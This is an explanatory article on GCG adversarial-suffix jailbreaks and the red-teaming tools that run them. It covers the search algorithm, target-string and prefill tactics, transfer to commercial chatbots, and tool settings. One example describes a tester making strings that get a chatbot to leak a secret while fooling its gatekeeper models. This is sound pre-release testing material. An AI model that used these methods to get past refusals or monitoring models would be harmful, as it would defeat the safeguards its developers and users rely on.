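# Automated red-teaming tools that run GCG-style attacks, and their use in testing before release

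## What is a GCG attack, and what does a red-teaming tool add to it?

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is a method for finding a string of text that makes a language model answer requests it would normally refuse. The string usually looks like gibberish, a mix of word fragments, punctuation and scraps of code. A computer finds it by trial and error, guided by the model's internals, and the attacker pastes it after the request. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, and several testing tools now include it. Some run a new search during the test (live optimisation), while others come with strings computed earlier (stored suffixes).

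A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, and repeats. This procedure can produce harmful text, so developers add refusal training, which is further training on example replies and human ratings that favour declining harmful requests. The resulting refusals often open with the same few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model from 2023, began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A jailbreak is any input that gets a model past this training.

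What an attacker can try depends on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can use them to compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if the input changed slightly. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read the output, as a customer of a commercial chatbot does. The GCG search needs white-box access, but someone without it can run the search on a surrogate model, one whose weights are available, and then try the resulting string on the tested model. When a string works on a model or request other than the one it was made for, this is called transfer, and it is much less reliable than success on the original.

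Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its failures. Developers do it before release, while they can still fix the model or hold it back. A developer has its own model's weights, so it can run GCG in full. If it plans to publish those weights, any future attacker will be able to do the same, so the white-box test reasonably represents the attacks the model could face.

### The quantity that the search lowers

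In a GCG attack, the tester picks a target string, the opening of a compliant reply, and GCG searches for an adversarial suffix that makes the model likely to begin that way. Zou and colleagues used "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. They decided against targeting a complete harmful answer because most requests have many possible answers, and the search would have to force one particular wording, perhaps an unlikely one. Targeting only the first word would be too loose, since a suffix telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" more likely without producing anything harmful. Restating the request in the target string keeps the search on topic.

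Write $x$ for everything the model reads before it replies, and $t_1, \dots, t_H$ for the tokens of the target string. The target loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(t_1,\dots,t_H \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

The loss is zero when the model is certain to produce the target string and grows without limit as that becomes less likely. Each term in the loss is calculated with the earlier target tokens already in place. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents invent new attack algorithms, defines the model's input to include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the formatting that separates the user's turn from the model's, as well as the request and the suffix. A suffix is fitted to all of this text at once.

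With the current suffix, a model might give the first token of a two-token target string a probability of 0.1, and the second a probability of 0.5 once the first is in place. The joint probability is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the loss, which is its negative natural logarithm, is 2.30 + 0.69 = 3.00 after rounding. If the search changes one token of the suffix and the two probabilities become 0.4 and 0.6, the joint probability rises to 0.24 and the loss falls to 0.92 + 0.51 = 1.43. A different swap might raise the second probability to 0.9 but leave the first at 0.1, for a joint probability of 0.09 and a loss of 2.41, so the search would select the first swap. Even with the first swap, a model that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities would open with the target string only about one time in four.

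### One step of the search

A suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000 allow 640,000 ways of changing a single token. Ideally the search would compute the loss for each of them and take the best. That would mean running the model 640,000 times for one small improvement, so GCG uses the gradient to decide which swaps deserve a try. With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, one step goes like this:

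1. Write each suffix token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's own entry and 0 everywhere else. Run the model forward and then backward to get the gradient of the target loss with respect to every entry, at every suffix position.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient (the "top-k", with k = 256). These are the tokens that should lower the loss most, if the gradient is right.
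3. The shortlists together hold 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps. Draw 512 of them at random, each changing one token of the suffix.
4. Run the model forward on each of the 512 altered suffixes and compute its actual target loss.
5. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and start again from there.

Zou and colleagues repeated this 500 times. Derya and Sunar ran the same loop for 600 steps in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026). The original algorithm compares the 512 candidates only with one another, not with the current suffix, so a step can increase the loss.

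### Why the gradient cannot make the choice alone

The first thing a language model does with a token is look up its embedding, a vector that stands for the token in all later computation. A lookup has no gradient. But multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table picks out the same row, and multiplication does have one, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain. A single backward pass therefore yields a number for every token in the vocabulary, including all those that are not in the suffix. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at some position, $e_a$ the embedding of the current token and $e_v$ that of a candidate, the estimated change in loss is

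$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx g \cdot (e_v - e_a).$$

This is a straight-line estimate, which works well for small movements. Swapping a token is never a small movement, because it jumps from one embedding to another, and the loss may curve a great deal between them. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that the part the estimate leaves out depends on the distance between the two embeddings. *TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies a related fault: the formula multiplies direction by step size, so a distant token can outrank one that lies in a better direction.

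The gradient estimate is poor at ranking the tokens on its own shortlist. Li and colleagues compared the predicted ranking of shortlisted tokens with the true one over 640 samples and found a concordance of 0.044, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Because they compared only shortlisted tokens, their result leaves open whether the shortlist beats a random draw. Cardoso and colleagues found evidence that it does when they used the same gradient to find text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Google's Gemma 2 2B. When they drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, helpful swaps were more common where the gradient was favourable, although they also found many good swaps that the gradient had ranked poorly. Among shortlisted tokens, helpful swaps were spread almost evenly across the ranks, but the top ranks held a disproportionate share of the total gain.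 The exact pattern may differ for jailbreaks, which they did not test, but the estimate is calculated in the same way.

GCG can use such a noisy gradient because it makes the final choice by the true loss, which it computes with forward passes. A poor shortlist therefore mostly just wastes computation. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) goes further, replacing the backward pass with a learned guess at the gradient and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Checking the candidates takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues count 256,000 model evaluations for one attack with 500 steps and 512 candidates per step.

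*Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) traces GCG's design to two older methods. HotFlip, from 2018, made the swap with the best gradient. AutoPrompt, from 2020, tested several candidates with forward passes, but only at one position chosen beforehand. GCG draws its candidates from all positions at once, a seemingly minor change that made a surprisingly large difference.

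### Why an agreeable opening tends to bring out the rest

Lowering the target loss only makes the model more likely to begin its answer with the target text. Zou and colleagues expected that a model most likely to start by agreeing would go on to comply. Qi and colleagues later gave the best-known explanation of why this often works. They compared models with refusal training, token by token, with their base versions and found that on harmful answers the two differed mainly in the first few tokens. After that, the trained model's predictions were close to the base model's. They call this shallow safety alignment.

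Two of their experiments show how strongly the first words of a reply affect whether the rest is harmful. When they forced the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no refusal training, to begin with an apology and a refusal, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they gave the refusal-trained models the first tokens of a harmful answer, the share rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. They suggest that the cause is the training data. People who write example replies do not write ones that start to help and then refuse. When the model learns from ratings of its own replies, it nearly always opens with a refusal, so it rarely gets a low rating for how it would continue after a harmful opening.

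Supplying the opening by hand in this way, known as prefilling, is a useful check on GCG because the result doesn't depend on whether the search succeeded. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) used prefilling to study the mechanism in small open models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a forced agreeable opening cut refusals from 100% to 3%. Kwon then blocked the early part of the reply from attending to the forced words. In a base model without safety training, this reduced harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere changed nothing. The opening therefore seems to work mostly through ordinary text continuation, much as a list usually follows a sentence that introduces one. These results cover only the effect of the opening, because a GCG suffix also changes the prompt, which prefilling leaves unchanged.

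Forcing a model to begin its reply agreeably does not always make it comply. On the larger Qwen2.5-7B, about a quarter of Kwon's replies were still refusals after the forced opening. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran 800 GCG attacks on four models from Meta and Google and labelled every reply by hand. Roughly nine in ten attacks failed on each model. Llama-2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma-2 rarely refused but tended to produce the agreeable opening and then stop short or drift into something harmless. Attacks that reached a lower target loss led to fewer refusals but more of these incomplete or harmless replies, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. Prefilling the opening, which takes the loss to zero, did not help much either, so for these models a low loss was poor evidence that an attack had succeeded.

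Part of the problem was the target string, the opening that the attack tries to make the model produce. Llama-3 tends to begin its replies with "Here" and seldom with "Sure", and Zhu and colleagues got lower losses and more successes when they changed that word. When they chose target strings to suit each model, GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 16% to 70%. A model can therefore look robust because the tester chose an opening it rarely uses.

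The wording of the forced opening still matters on newer models. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested forced openings on 50 models with public weights. Across recent models from each family, a general expression of agreement succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, while one that named the request succeeded 47.1% of the time, which supports the 2023 decision to restate the request. Some reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, produced harmful material in the thinking and then refused in the answer.

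Developers can train against the weakness. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a reply starts with harmful text and then turns into a refusal, and the model became more robust to several attacks. But *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as concentrated in the first few output tokens.

### One suffix for many requests and several models

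Basic GCG makes one suffix for one request on one model, and the suffix can overfit to that request. *Claudini* tested GCG variants on one of OpenAI's safety classifiers, using a verdict of "safe" as the target string, so the method does not depend on the target being a friendly phrase. The strongest existing variant, optimised on a single request, reduced the target loss on that request to 0.02. On 40 other requests the loss was 0.91, and the attack succeeded on 48% of them. A variant designed by an AI agent had a higher loss on the original request, 0.13, but a lower loss on the others, 0.23, and succeeded on 80% of them.

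Zou and colleagues dealt with this by optimising one suffix over 25 requests, each with its own target string. At every step, the algorithm scales each request's gradient to the same length, adds the gradients up, and uses the total to choose the shortlist of swaps. It then keeps the swap with the lowest summed loss. The search starts with the first request and adds another only when the current suffix works on all those included so far. They found that this gave better results than starting with all 25.

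The attack can also sum over several models in the same way. Their gradients can be added directly if the models split text into the same tokens, as different sizes of one model family usually do. The reasoning is that a suffix optimized to work on several models at once is more likely to work on a model that wasn't used in the optimization.

### What the method achieved in 2023

Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, a collection of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests, for their experiments. They reported the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or requests in which the attack succeeds. A string counted as a success if the model produced it exactly, and a request did if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply, which sometimes took human judgement to decide.

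| Test | GCG, Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt, Vicuna-7B | GCG, Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | 88% | 25% | 57% | 3% |
| One request, its own suffix | 99% | 95% | 56% | 45% |
| One suffix, the 25 requests it was made on | 100% | 96% | 88% | 36% |
| The same suffix, 100 new requests | 98% | 98% | 84% | 35% |

The two methods performed about equally on requests to Vicuna-7B, since almost anything worked on it. Llama-2 is the better test because it had much more thorough refusal training. On Llama-2, the single suffix had a higher success rate on its 25 requests than separate suffixes had on 100, but this comparison is loose because the two sets of requests differ. Two other search methods of the time had success rates of at most 1% on Llama-2.

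The paper became famous because its attacks transferred to commercial chatbots. The team made suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and tried them on 388 requests. Without a suffix, the requests succeeded 1.8% of the time on GPT-3.5, 8.0% on GPT-4 and 0% on Claude 2. The best single suffix for each model raised those rates to 47.4%, 34.5% and 1.8%. Counting a request as broken if any of several suffixes worked, the rates were 86.6%, 46.9% and 2.1%. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which probably raised the GPT-3.5 success rates, as the researchers noted. They had also warned the companies before publishing and expected their examples to stop working.

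These numbers describe older models that nobody would release today, but the search method is still in use. *Claudini* counts more than 30 methods derived from it, and the streamlined version by Li and colleagues succeeded on 88.7% of requests against Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from 2026. Results vary widely between models. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tested standard GCG on five open models of about the same size with the same 100 requests, and success ranged from 11% on a DeepSeek model to 94% on a Mistral one. Putting the string in front of the request raised the rate on one of the five, Qwen2.5-7B, from 45% to 60%.

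### The parts of a red-teaming tool

On its own, GCG returns a string and a loss, which is enough for a researcher with one model on one machine. A team testing a product can use GCG as the module that produces the attack, but it also needs a connection to the tested model, a scorer that judges the replies, and a report. Gray Swan, an AI security company whose founding team includes creators of GCG, distributes the attack module alone as a package called nanoGCG. It runs the search on open models in a few lines of Python, and the user has to supply the other parts.

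PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, shows what a red-teaming tool adds to the attack itself. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes six components. "Targets" connect to the model, whether it runs on the tester's own machine or as a commercial service over the internet, and retry when the connection fails. "Datasets" hold the requests and prompt templates. "Converters" rewrite a request before it is sent, for example by translating or encoding it. "Orchestrators" combine these pieces into an attack, "scorers" evaluate the responses, and "memory" stores the whole exchange.

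GCG doesn't include a connection to the finished product. It runs on a model whose weights are in local memory, but a product usually has more than the weights. It may also have a system prompt and filters on its input and output, so a suffix that works on the bare model may never reach the model in the product. Testing this requires a connection that sends the finished prompt through the same interface customers use.

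The missing scorer is a more serious gap, because the target loss is a poor substitute for one. The loss measures how likely the opening of a reply is, and the 800 hand-labelled replies of Zhu and colleagues show that this can be a poor guide to the rest. A scorer evaluates the actual reply. It may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model given grading instructions. Garak, an open-source scanner now developed at NVIDIA, calls it a detector. The ASR is a count of the scorer's decisions, so it includes the scorer's mistakes.

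A red-teaming tool can also keep a record of its attacks. PyRIT stores the original request, the altered version sent to the model, and the reply in its memory, and can export all of it for other red-teamers or the people responsible for the product. Teams need such a record to rerun a successful attack after a fix and check that it now fails.

A tool can also offer other attacks alongside GCG, as PyRIT does with PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, which need only black-box access. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) gives as a main reason for automating that a team can cover far more of the possible failures than it could by hand. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, testing at scale also lets the team estimate how often a failure occurs, while a single manual attempt can show only that it is possible.

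This convenience makes testers more likely to run the same attack, with the same settings, on every model. In an adaptive attack, the tester redesigns and tunes the attack for a particular model or defence. Zhu and colleagues did this when they looked at how Llama-3 usually begins its replies and matched the target string to that. The attack's success rate rose from 16% to 70% without a new search algorithm.

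## Which tools run the optimisation themselves?

nanoGCG, Broken Hill, PyRIT, garak and OpenRT can all run a new GCG search during a test. Each of them needs the model's weights, a request and a target string. They differ mainly in what they do with the suffix once the search ends. nanoGCG hands it to the tester and stops. garak and OpenRT go on to send it to the model and score the reply, and the other two fall somewhere in between.

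### nanoGCG: the search on its own

A tester runs nanoGCG from a short Python script. The script loads a model with Transformers, a library from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. It then passes the model, its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the request and the target string to a single function. The search runs on the same machine as the script, which in practice needs a graphics card (GPU). Gray Swan AI released the package as a strong baseline for other people to build on, which probably explains why it has few other features.

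The package's default settings run the 2023 algorithm without later modifications, according to *nanoGCG*, Gray Swan AI's guide to the code. However, the default run stops after 250 steps, while Zou and colleagues ran 500, so a tester who reports "nanoGCG with default settings" has run a shorter search than the original paper did. Several later improvements are available as options. One, probe sampling, uses a small model such as GPT-2 to screen the candidate swaps, so that the large model has fewer to check. Gray Swan AI measured a speed-up of up to 2.9 times from probe sampling, about half of what the paper that proposed it suggests is possible.

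The most useful addition for product testing is that the tester can put the adversarial string anywhere in the user's message, and the message can be part of a longer conversation. The tester writes the conversation as a list of messages, including the system prompt and any earlier replies from the model, and puts a placeholder where the string should go. In Gray Swan AI's example, the user demands obedience and the assistant agrees before the user makes the harmful request. Because GCG fits the string to everything the model reads, a tester who knows a product's system prompt should include it in the search. Eddoubi and colleagues found that the string's position can also matter.

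The function returns the string with the lowest loss, that loss, and a log of the string and loss at every step. The best string may not be the last one, because a GCG step can increase the loss. An option stops the search early once the model's most likely tokens match the target string exactly. The result doesn't include a reply from the model, so the tester still has to send the finished prompt and read the reply.

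A string found by the search can also fail when someone pastes it into a chat window. The search works on tokens, but a chat window accepts text, and a tokenizer doesn't always split text back into the tokens that produced it. For example, if the search puts the token "ab" next to the token "c", the tokenizer might split the pasted text "abc" into "a" and "bc". The model then gets a different input from the one that scored well. By default, nanoGCG discards any candidate whose tokens change when they are converted to text and back.

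### Broken Hill: a tool for penetration testers

Bishop Fox, a penetration testing firm that companies hire to break into their systems, released Broken Hill in September 2024. Its developer, Ben Lincoln, explains in Bishop Fox's *Broken Hill* that the original research code needed very expensive data-centre GPUs. Lincoln wanted to attack somewhat smaller models, such as Microsoft's Phi family, on a consumer card like the Nvidia RTX 4090. The longer-term goal was to build "the sqlmap of LLM testing", a reference to a program that finds and exploits a common type of database flaw with little help from its user.

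Broken Hill saves memory mostly by trying fewer swaps at a time. By default it tests 48 candidates per step instead of the 512 that Zou and colleagues used, which typically lets it attack a model with two billion parameters on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. It can also run without a GPU. Early versions were very slow in this mode because, Bishop Fox found, they used a number format that suits GPUs but can be very slow on ordinary processors. After the fix, the time for a two-step test fell from more than 25 hours to a little over three minutes. At that pace, a full 500-step run would still take more than half a day.

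The tester gives Broken Hill a request, a target string and a folder with the model's files. Instead of writing the request and target string, the tester can type a short phrase describing the forbidden material, and the tool will generate them from it. Bishop Fox's *Broken Hill documentation* also recommends naming the model's chat template, the formatting that marks where each speaker's turn begins. Automatic detection is unreliable, and a suffix made with the wrong template is likely to fail outside the tool.

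#### Filters

Broken Hill lets the tester restrict what the search may produce, because a string that breaks the model is useless to a penetration tester if the product rejects it before the model reads it. Bishop Fox's *All command-line options* describes two kinds of filter. The first removes tokens from the pool before the search draws its candidates. It can exclude special tokens, non-ASCII characters, or anything on a list of profanities and slurs. The second checks each whole candidate string, for example by its length, its repetitions, or whether it matches a pattern that the tester supplies. Removing tokens beforehand avoids spending computation on candidates that the tool would later reject, but only a check on the whole string can enforce something like a length limit.

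Some of the filters exist for less obvious reasons. One excludes offensive words, because a client will take a report better if it isn't full of them. Testers can also exclude the names of all languages except the one they are working in. If the search happens to insert the word "Deutsch", the model may refuse in German, and the tool's detection rules may not recognise the refusal and may record it as a success.

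If every candidate fails the filters, Broken Hill widens its shortlists and may draw more candidates. It can also lengthen or shorten the string, if the tester allows this. Strict filters still leave fewer strings to choose from, so a search that fails may have failed because the filters were too strict. The tester can check by running the same search without the filters.

#### Checks against randomised versions of the model

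At each step, Broken Hill takes the candidate with the lowest loss, has the model generate a reply, and checks the reply against rules for recognising a jailbreak. This is already more checking than nanoGCG does. Because a single reply can succeed by luck, the tester can also ask for extra replies to the same prompt, each with a different random seed (the number that determines the random choices). For example, Bishop Fox considers a string that works in one of four such trials unlikely to work against the same model on somebody else's computer.

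The extra replies need some randomness to differ. The tester adds it by changing the temperature, which controls how freely the model departs from its most likely tokens. Bishop Fox suggests that raising it slightly, from 1.0 to between 1.001 and 1.01, is probably enough.

Broken Hill can also use the number of successful replies to guide its search. With the rollback option on, it returns to an earlier string whenever the number of jailbreaks falls. It can also roll back when the loss rises, but Bishop Fox advises against this because the loss is not a good direct indicator of the attack's strength. Zhu and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from replies they labelled by hand.

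These "randomised versions" all use the same weights. Lincoln hopes the check will also weed out strings that would fail on a copy that runs in a different environment or uses different quantisation (storing the weights at another numerical precision). It seems reasonable to guess that a string that barely works on one copy will fail on a slightly different one, but the tester can confirm this only by trying the string on the other copy, not by sampling repeatedly from the first.

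Lincoln's worked example includes this last step. A colleague, Derek Rush, had built a training exercise in which a music-shop chatbot holds a secret, and other "gatekeeper" models check whether the customer's question and the chatbot's answer are appropriate for a music shop. Lincoln used Broken Hill to make two sets of strings, one to make the chatbot disclose the secret and the other to make the gatekeepers approve the exchange. The filters kept both sets within the exercise's rules for valid input. A script then tried every combination of the most promising strings on the running exercise, with several variations of the model, and kept the combinations that worked.

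This is a more realistic test than making a bare model say "Sure", because the attack had to get through a system of several parts. However, Lincoln knew that the exercise used Phi-3 by default and had a copy to attack. When the client doesn't provide the weights, Bishop Fox suggests building a library of strings in advance, and the test then depends on whether those strings transfer to the client's model.

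Broken Hill can write its results to a file, including the strings and the model's replies. It saves its state after every step by default, so a tester can resume an interrupted run and should get the same result as an uninterrupted one would give. The tool does not send the string to a product, so Lincoln needed a separate script for that in the music-shop example.

### PyRIT: a cloud job that produces a suffix

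Most of PyRIT sends prompts and reads replies. Its GCG search needs model weights and a large GPU, so Microsoft put it in a separate module for attacks that testers run beforehand. Microsoft marks the module as experimental on its reference page, *pyrit.auxiliary_attacks*, so its interface may change in any release without the usual notice.

The documented way to run it is on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's *Generating GCG Suffixes Using Azure Machine Learning* is a notebook, a document that mixes explanation with code and its output, and it goes through the process:

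1. Connect to an Azure Machine Learning workspace, which requires a subscription.
2. Build an environment, a package of the software that the search needs.
3. Write two small files, one with the model and search settings and the other with the location of the requests, and submit them as a job.
4. Wait for the job to finish and download the result.

The job runs on a rented machine whose GPU should have at least 24 GB of memory. An older version of Microsoft's instructions specified 32 GB and used Phi-3-mini as its example. The job produces a file listing the suffixes and their losses in order, and the last suffix is the one to use.

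Microsoft's *Auxiliary Attacks* describes GCG as something to run before other attacks. PyRIT's SuffixAppendConverter adds the finished suffix to each prompt, which PyRIT then handles like any other. The tested model can be a commercial service whose weights the tester has never seen. This is convenient, but testers can easily lose track of which model the suffix was made for. If the suffix fails against a different model, that may only show that it didn't transfer.

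#### The documented run of May 2026

The notebook includes the output of a real job, which finished on 23 May 2026. It attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with five training requests from AdvBench. Microsoft set the number of steps to 5 and tried 64 candidates at each step, but the output shows "Steps run: 30" and a final loss of 1.19.

Part of the explanation is in the notebook's code. The line that prints "Steps run" counts the entries in the result file, and an entry need not be a step. The text of the notebook describes the list as having one entry per training step, but then a five-step search would leave 5 entries, or 25 if the program ran five steps for each of the five requests. To get 30, the program probably treated each request separately and also recorded the starting string each time:

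$$5 \text{ requests} \times (1 \text{ starting entry} + 5 \text{ steps}) = 30 \text{ entries}.$$

The final suffix fits this explanation. The search began with 20 exclamation marks and replaced five of them with ordinary English words. Each standard GCG step changes one token, so five steps can change at most five. If the program had spent 25 steps improving one suffix, it would almost certainly have replaced more of the exclamation marks.

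So the suffix that the notebook prints probably comes from five steps on the last request alone. A tester who assumed it was a single suffix optimised over 30 steps for all five requests would overestimate both how much it had been optimised and the range of requests it was made for. Five steps with 64 candidates each produce 320 altered suffixes, compared with 256,000 in a full run with the settings of Zou and colleagues.

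The loss needs some care as well. The target loss as defined earlier is a sum over the tokens of the target string, but programs of this kind usually report an average per token. If 1.19 is an average, the typical probability of a target token (strictly, the geometric mean) is

$$e^{-1.19} \approx 0.30.$$

An average loss of 1.19 per token corresponds to a probability of roughly 30% for each token, but the model has to produce all the tokens in a row. For a target string of ten tokens, the losses would sum to 11.9, and the probability of the whole string would be about 1 in 150,000. If 1.19 were the sum instead of the average, the model would produce the whole string about 30% of the time. The same number can therefore describe a nearly hopeless suffix or a fairly good one, so a report that quotes a loss should state whether it is an average or a sum.

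An average also doesn't show which tokens are hard to elicit. If nine of the ten tokens have a probability of 0.9 each, the remaining one must have a probability of about 1 in 57,000 to bring the average to 1.19. If that is the first token, the model will almost never start its reply in the intended way, even though it would easily continue from there. This pattern is plausible for a model with refusal training, because most of the target string restates the request and is easy to predict after an agreeable first word.

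Microsoft presents the run as a small baseline, and it shows that the module worked in May 2026. The notebook ends after printing the suffix and includes no reply from Llama-2, so it doesn't show whether the attack succeeded.

### garak: a live probe that is off by default

garak calls its attacks probes, and its live GCG search is the probe suffix.GCG. The tester can supply one request with its target string, or a file with many such pairs. If they supply neither, the probe samples requests from AdvBench, 50 by default. The documentation for garak gives default limits of 500 steps and 128 candidates per step, with an early stop on success.

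In a single scan, garak's probe generates the suffixes, tries them on the model and passes the replies to a detector, so users don't have to move suffixes between tools themselves. The results appear alongside those of garak's other attacks. The probe works only if garak can load the model's weights, which rules out commercial chatbots.

Garak's live probe, suffix.GCG, is off by default, probably because it needs so much compute. With the default settings of 50 requests, 500 steps and 128 candidates, a single probe could require 3.2 million evaluations of the model. Another probe with GCG in its name is on by default, but it only sends stored suffixes. Someone who sees "GCG" in a garak report therefore needs to check which probe ran, since only suffix.GCG searches for a weakness in the model being tested.

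### Frameworks that include GCG among many attacks

Larger frameworks now include GCG among many other attacks. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory with 37 attacks. Two of them, GCG and a method that makes small changes to an image, need white-box access. OpenRT can reach models over the internet or run them locally, but only the local ones provide gradients. Like garak, it runs the whole process. For each attack it records the original request, the altered prompt, the reply, the cost and whether the attack succeeded, which is determined using a list of keywords or another language model.

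A framework can include an attack that its developers did not run in their evaluation. Wang and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and reported average success rates from 13.4% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 72.5% on DeepSeek-V3.2. They say they evaluated 37 attacks "strictly within the black-box setting", but GCG cannot run in that setting. Their results table for the ten models that accept images has 35 rows, one for every attack except the two that need white-box access. The averages therefore do not measure GCG's success rate. With enough hardware, they could have run GCG on the tested models that have public weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

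Dreadnode, a company that sells AI security tools, lists more than 100 attacks in its *Attacks Reference*, including standard GCG and several methods derived from it, such as Faster-GCG by Li and colleagues. Dreadnode recommends running the white-box attacks on open-weight surrogate models, in the hope that the results will transfer to the model the customer cares about.

The same reference has tables of suggested attacks for each computing budget, type of model and known defence, and none of them includes GCG. For testing robustness to suffixes, Dreadnode suggests BEAST, which also searches for a suffix but doesn't use gradients. Dreadnode's *AI Red Teaming* describes an AI agent that chooses the attacks after the tester explains the goal of the test in plain language. If the agent follows similar advice, it may never choose GCG, so a tester who wants a gradient attack should ask for one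 by name and check the results to confirm that it ran.

### The five tools compared

All these tools depend on other software that changes quickly, so their upkeep affects which models they can attack. Broken Hill is the most exposed to these changes. Bishop Fox supports it only on Python 3.11 and requires exact versions of its libraries, because so many of them introduce changes that break it. The release that made CPU processing practical moved to a late-2024 version of Transformers. A model with a newer design may not load until somebody updates that library, and the update may break something else.

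nanoGCG should be easier to keep working, since the tester loads the model before handing it over, but its development has slowed. SourcePulse's *nanoGCG by GraySwanAI*, a page on a site that tracks open-source projects, puts the last change to its code at around the middle of 2025. PyRIT's module has the opposite problem: Microsoft is still changing it, and advises anyone who depends on it to stay on one version.

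| Tool | Access needed | Hardware | Output | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGCG | Weights, loaded through Transformers | Tester's own or rented machine, in practice with a GPU | String with the lowest loss, and a log of every step | Last code change around mid-2025 |
| Broken Hill | Weights, as downloaded files | 24 GB consumer GPU for about two billion parameters, or a CPU at much lower speed | Strings, replies and detected jailbreaks, in a file | First release September 2024; later releases made CPU processing much faster and added Mac and Windows support; Python 3.11 only |
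| PyRIT's GCG module | Weights, loaded by the Azure job | Azure machine with at least 24 GB of GPU memory | File of suffixes and losses; a converter adds the chosen suffix to prompts | Experimental; documented run in May 2026; may change without notice |
| garak's suffix.GCG | Weights that garak can load | Tester's own or rented machine, in practice with a GPU | Replies with the detector's verdicts | Part of the stable release, off by default |
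| OpenRT's GCG attack | Weights of a locally run model | Tester's own or rented machine, in practice with a GPU | Record of the prompt, reply, cost and verdict | Introduced in 2026, with a promise of long-term maintenance |

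## How is a run configured, and what does it cost?

The same GCG tool can run very different amounts of search on the same model, depending on its settings. nanoGCG's defaults allow 250 steps with 512 candidates each, or 128,000 candidate evaluations for one request. The sample script in Gray Swan AI's guide sets 500 steps but only 64 candidates per step, or 32,000 evaluations. That is an eighth of the 256,000 that Zou and colleagues used in the original search, but readers can't tell how much search a tester ran if the report says only "GCG".

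### Requests and target strings

In *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Jia, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that suffixes for Llama-2-7B-Chat were easy to make for requests about fraud and hard to make for requests about pornography. They also removed duplicates from AdvBench before choosing 50 requests. garak samples AdvBench at random by default, so its 50 requests may include near-repeats. The tester should send each request without a suffix first, because a request that the model already answers can't show whether the suffix works.

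A longer target string can make the attack succeed more often, but the search takes longer. When Jia and colleagues extended the usual agreeable opening with a statement that the output is harmful, the attack's success rate on their 50 requests rose from 54% to 82%. The average search went from 510 to 955 steps, with a limit of 1,000, and the total computing time went from 38 to 72 hours.

Small changes to the opening's wording also matter, and prefilling is a quick way to test them. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) prefilled the model's reply with three versions of the standard opening: the original, one with a colon and a line break added, and one rewritten as a title. Counting a request as broken if any version worked raised the success rate by up to 38 percentage points over the original alone, to 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B, but only to 22% on Gemma-7B.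 A tester can screen several openings this way in minutes, without a search, and then run GCG on the best one. GCG must also be able to make the model produce the opening, so Zhu and colleagues looked for openings that both worked when prefilled and had a low loss.

### Chat template and system prompt

A suffix made without the product's system prompt can fail for that reason alone. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) trained three models never to output the word "purple", a simple rule that makes success unambiguous. They also added a system prompt forbidding the word. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, suffixes made without this prompt failed 86.3% of the time, compared with 0.7% for suffixes made with it. On the other two models, the system prompt hardly helped, even against suffixes made without it.

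Testing with the old suffixes is useful because it roughly matches an attack by someone who doesn't know the system prompt. But the 86.3% figure depends more on that lack of knowledge than on the model's robustness, and attackers can learn system prompts through leaks.

Removing the chat template can also make a model easier to attack. After Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2 further on examples with adversarial suffixes, GCG could not make it write the forbidden word with the usual template in place. When they removed the template, the model avoided the word only 7.7% of the time. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave the template out, but a customer typing into a chat window can't. The tester should therefore decide which of these attackers the test represents before choosing the template.

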